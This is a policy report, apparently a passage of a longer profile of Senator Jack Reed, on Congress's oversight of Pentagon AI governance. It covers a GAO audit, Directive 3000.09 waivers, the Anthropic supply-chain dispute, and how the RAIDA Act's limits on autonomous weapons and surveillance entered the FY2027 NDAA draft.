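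Some of these problems began before Hegseth's strategy. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to share information, stopped meeting in late 2024, under the Biden administration, and didn't meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

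From June to August 2025, GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four said their offices had not identified its operational risks. GAO cautions that ten projects are too few to generalize from, since the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, the Marine Corps complained in the survey that it couldn't get the department's responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that it couldn't see enough of how vendors' proprietary models worked.

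The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing problem, but GAO set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one to set a timeline for defining the AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but a year later GAO had received no further information. By then the FY2025 act had ordered much the same work, so another order might achieve little unless Congress follows it up.

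### Reed's questions in May 2026

Reed had a chance to follow up in public on May 19, 2026, when Michael and three officials from the military services testified before the subcommittee on emerging threats. The deadlines for setting up the steering committee and the sandbox task force had passed seven weeks earlier, and the assessment team was due in less than two weeks. Reed asked how much each witness had requested for research in fiscal year 2027, how that compared with the year before, and where the largest increases and cuts were.

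The answers touched on AI. Michael described a request for about $1 billion more in core research funding, plus two large separate requests for computing power and for a group working on autonomous warfare. Reed asked whether the White House budget office would include them, and Michael said yes. The Air Force's witness said her service had accepted some near-term risk in autonomous AI to pay for other priorities. Reed didn't ask what that meant, and none of his questions concerned the CDAO or the rules for using AI.

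Other senators raised the rules for AI, but nobody asked about the groups that the FY2026 act had created to work on them. Such a question might have drawn a specific answer. When Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, asked Michael about a biotechnology office that Congress had ordered the year before, he replied that the department had named a leader and drafted a charter, which he believed it had shared with her staff.

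At this budget hearing, Reed used his time with the CDAO's boss on budget totals. One transcript can't show everything he asked the Pentagon, and members also receive classified briefings on AI. The clearest public follow-up on one of the new groups came from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the steering committee.

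## What limits on autonomous weapons has Reed supported?

Reed accepts that the military will use autonomous weapons, including lethal ones. He has supported requiring people to decide when to use them and, in most cases, to keep the ability to shut them down. In June 2026, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense (RAIDA) Act, which would write those limits into law. The bill borrows heavily from the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09.

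### Human judgment without manual control

The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive doesn't require manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. On that reading, a commander exercises judgment by choosing the weapon, the place and the time, and could send an armed drone into an area where only enemy vehicles are moving and let it pick which ones to hit.

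The directive enforces this standard through two reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. Before the military uses the weapon, it must pass a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

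Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements in cases of "urgent military need". The Pentagon can therefore field a weapon without the usual review if its deputy secretary approves.

### Congress asks for notice

In three successive defense acts, the first two passed while Reed was chairman, Congress required the Pentagon to report on how it used the directive but did not change the policy itself.

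| Act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons for it | In a briefing within 30 days |
| FY2025 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| FY2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | In writing within 30 days |

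None of these rules lets Congress stop a weapon. Congress can receive notice of a waiver a month after the deputy secretary signs it, when troops may already be using the system. The notice goes to the defense committees rather than the public, and it must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

Section 1061 also has a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close. The Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it doesn't have to tell the committees if the waiver runs longer. Basumallik and colleagues warn that a waiver from an earlier year might not show up in the annual reports either.

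### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* reports that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to let the Pentagon use the model as it saw fit. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would essentially blacklist it. The Pentagon could also have invoked the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt its model to military needs.

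Anthropic rejected the demand on Thursday. On Friday Reed, Wicker, Coons and Mitch McConnell of Kentucky sent both sides a private letter urging them to resolve the dispute, according to an Axios report excerpted in Briefly's *Scoop*. Coons and McConnell lead the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, so the letter came from the four senators with the most say over Pentagon policy and spending. The reported contents don't show them taking a side on Anthropic's limits. Wicker had already told Axios that if Anthropic didn't go along, "there are other sources".

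The letter didn't produce a settlement. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on Reed's committee, blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. The RAIDA Act is partly a response to that complaint. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* reports that the dispute prompted Coons and Reed to write it. The bill gives Anthropic only some of what it wanted. It restricts domestic surveillance, but it permits autonomous weapons and has no rule on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that refuses its terms.

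### What the RAIDA Act would require

Coons and Reed introduced S. 4707, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), on June 8, 2026. The bill begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", and the same sentence calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The rest of the bill deals mainly with oversight.

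Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. Operators would need a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to make sure systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers would look for unexpected behavior and check that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that misbehaves.

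The bill keeps the directive's two reviews but changes who conducts them. The directive requires three officials to agree at each review, including the under secretary for policy, who would have no required role under the bill. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the CDAO's boss, would be the sole reviewer, though he would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon goes into use. On this point the bill looks weaker than the policy it would put into law, although a new working group would advise on the department's wider interests.

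Other parts are stricter. An approval would expire after three years, and the weapon would then need another review. Older systems that passed or escaped review under the directive would also have to go through the new process.

The bill also sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous their failure would be. A summary from Senator Chris Coons' office, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), describes this as scaling human oversight to risk. The bill doesn't do that for weapons, because it attaches no extra duty to the more dangerous level, though it does require a privacy assessment for other AI at the higher level.

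Three uses of AI would be off limits unless another statute allowed them:

- deciding to launch a nuclear weapon
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a warrant
- using lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Several of the bill's exceptions cover familiar or defensive weapons, such as mines and supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Another covers autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which is hard to reconcile with the bill's rules for AI in general. That exception could make it unclear whether the rules apply to software that recommends targets but doesn't fire at them.

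The most important exception would allow a weapon that no person continuously monitors if the secretary of defense first found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the four congressional defense committees, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The safety and reliability test is tougher than the one in the sponsors' summary, which requires a manual override only until AI is about as reliable as "manned systems". Courts may reject the committee veto, because the Supreme Court struck down a one-house veto over executive decisions in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

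The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to an exempted weapon. The bill therefore treats judgment and supervision as separate requirements, as the directive does, and a weapon could meet the judgment requirement without meeting the supervision requirement.

### What Reed said about it

In a statement on the RAIDA Act, Reed said that the military needs every technical advantage it can get and that the Pentagon also needs an AI strategy with "sensible safeguards". He called the bill "a practical first step" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

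He also wanted the United States to "formalize international norms for military and civilian uses of AI". The norms would regulate areas where "full human control over the technology is essential". That is stronger than the bill's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be satisfied without full control. Reed didn't name the areas, though the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is an obvious candidate. The bill doesn't direct anyone to negotiate international rules.

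Coons put more weight on the Anthropic dispute. He called it un-American to threaten companies that balk at illegal demands, and argued that such threats would drive industry away from working with the government. Reed's statement didn't mention the dispute.

Beyond autonomous weapons, Reed and a bipartisan group of colleagues proposed a framework in 2024 for federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, to guard against extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

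### From Reed's bill to the committee's draft

Two days after Coons and Reed introduced the RAIDA Act, the Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill, S. 4784, that contained most of it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's language largely tracks theirs and that the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The sponsors therefore didn't have to win a vote to add it. Section 1647 of S. 4784 has the same heading as the RAIDA Act's main section (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).

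Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, supplied another substantial part of the committee's draft. The draft requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That phrase, one of the draft's main ones, comes from Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and doesn't appear in the RAIDA Act. Section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force, probably comes from Kelly's bill too.

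The combined text is more specific than the directive about what human judgment involves. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to give their operators enough data to monitor them. They would also have to record how they selected targets, which would help investigators after a mistaken strike. A central repository, which the RAIDA Act did not include, would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The text also extends the nuclear ban, which had covered decisions to launch a weapon, to decisions to detonate one.

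The draft described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons only when "appropriate levels of human judgment" are missing. A weapon that meets that standard could still choose its own targets and kill people, so the draft is less strict than the headline suggests.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include a way to identify who authorized, supervised or ended a use of force. The Pentagon would write the detailed rules, giving it much more freedom than the Senate draft does.

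The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to advance the bill. Its announcement, *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, doesn't give Reed's vote, but his comments suggest that he voted yes. He called advancing the bill "a necessary step in a multi-step process" and promised to keep trying to improve it. He said it strengthened oversight and forced the secretary of defense to be more accountable to Congress. Reed did not mention the provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, though Wicker did in his statement.

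Kelly voted against the bill although he had contributed to it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that he objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the president defying Congress by going to war with Iran.

### Objections to the text

Critics can fairly call the surveillance limits weak. The Arms Control Association finds them less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The RAIDA Act's limit applies whatever the source of the data, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it just by buying information from a commercial broker. But the act exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", which, read broadly, would allow any surveillance that is already legal.

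The text also endorses lethal autonomy. It contains no rule against machines selecting human targets, and it includes an instruction to use as much autonomy as practicable. Elsewhere, the committee's bill provides for a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Coons and Reed defend their approach in the summary of the RAIDA Act, calling human oversight "not a brake on adoption" but the foundation for it. They argue that China and Russia are moving quickly, and that the United States risks losing its military advantage if it doesn't match them. Their position is coherent, but it addresses the worry about falling behind better than the moral objection to such weapons.

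Even the nuclear ban is narrower than some Democrats wanted. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions, but the committee left out the targeting ban.

Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Senate draft doesn't mention the directive's waiver process. It is therefore unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip reviews in an emergency. A Pentagon policy can't override a statute, so the safest reading is that he couldn't waive anything the law required. Pentagon lawyers might disagree, and Congress could avoid the dispute by stating who can waive what. The RAIDA Act has one waiver of its own, for the updated legal review before a weapon goes into use. The research under secretary could grant it because of a conflict or a "compelling national interest", and it could last more than a year, with no stated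 maximum.

Detailed rules also risk going out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having them expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit the subject. The RAIDA Act's rules have no expiry date, though its annual reports would end in 2037. Its central standard is so flexible, however, that vagueness seems a greater danger than rigidity. The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. The RAIDA Act mostly keeps the existing definition.

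A more practical weakness is that the draft relies on the testing office to check that these systems work. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepts that cut, the required testing could also go unfinished, as the Pentagon's responsible-AI tasks did.

### A rewrite of the directive and a stalled bill

The best argument for putting limits in law is that a president can easily reopen the Pentagon's policy, as President Trump did on June 5, 2026, three days before Coons and Reed introduced their bill. He ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that in the same memorandum he told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. He didn't call for removing human judgment from the directive.

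No revised directive appears to have become public since the September 3 deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the date or finished the rewrite without releasing it. If it did change the directive, the FY2024 act required it to brief the defense committees within 30 days, so Reed could know about a change that has not been made public.

The Senate draft would set a minimum that any new directive had to meet, but the bill has been stuck since a July vote to limit debate failed. Democrats opposed taking it up because Trump was continuing the war without authorization from Congress. Legis1 reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, refused to treat the bill as "business as usual." In *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2026), Wicker blamed Schumer for delaying a bipartisan bill that would have gained another 86 amendments, split evenly between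 the parties. Neither man's stated complaint was about the limits on autonomous weapons.

LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records further motions to take up the bill through July 27, but no second vote on limiting debate. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House arranged to attach the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections bill, which gives negotiators another dispute to settle.

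On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong limits in the final NDAA. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a Republican summary of the defense spending bill, still referred to the NDAA by its Senate bill number. There is no sign that the NDAA had become law by early December.

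The committees' leaders could still negotiate a final text without a Senate vote on S. 4784. They would have to keep either the Senate's detailed rules or the House committee's order to write new ones, or drop both. If they don't finish before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Reed, as the likely chair, could then put the RAIDA Act's language into the next base text himself.
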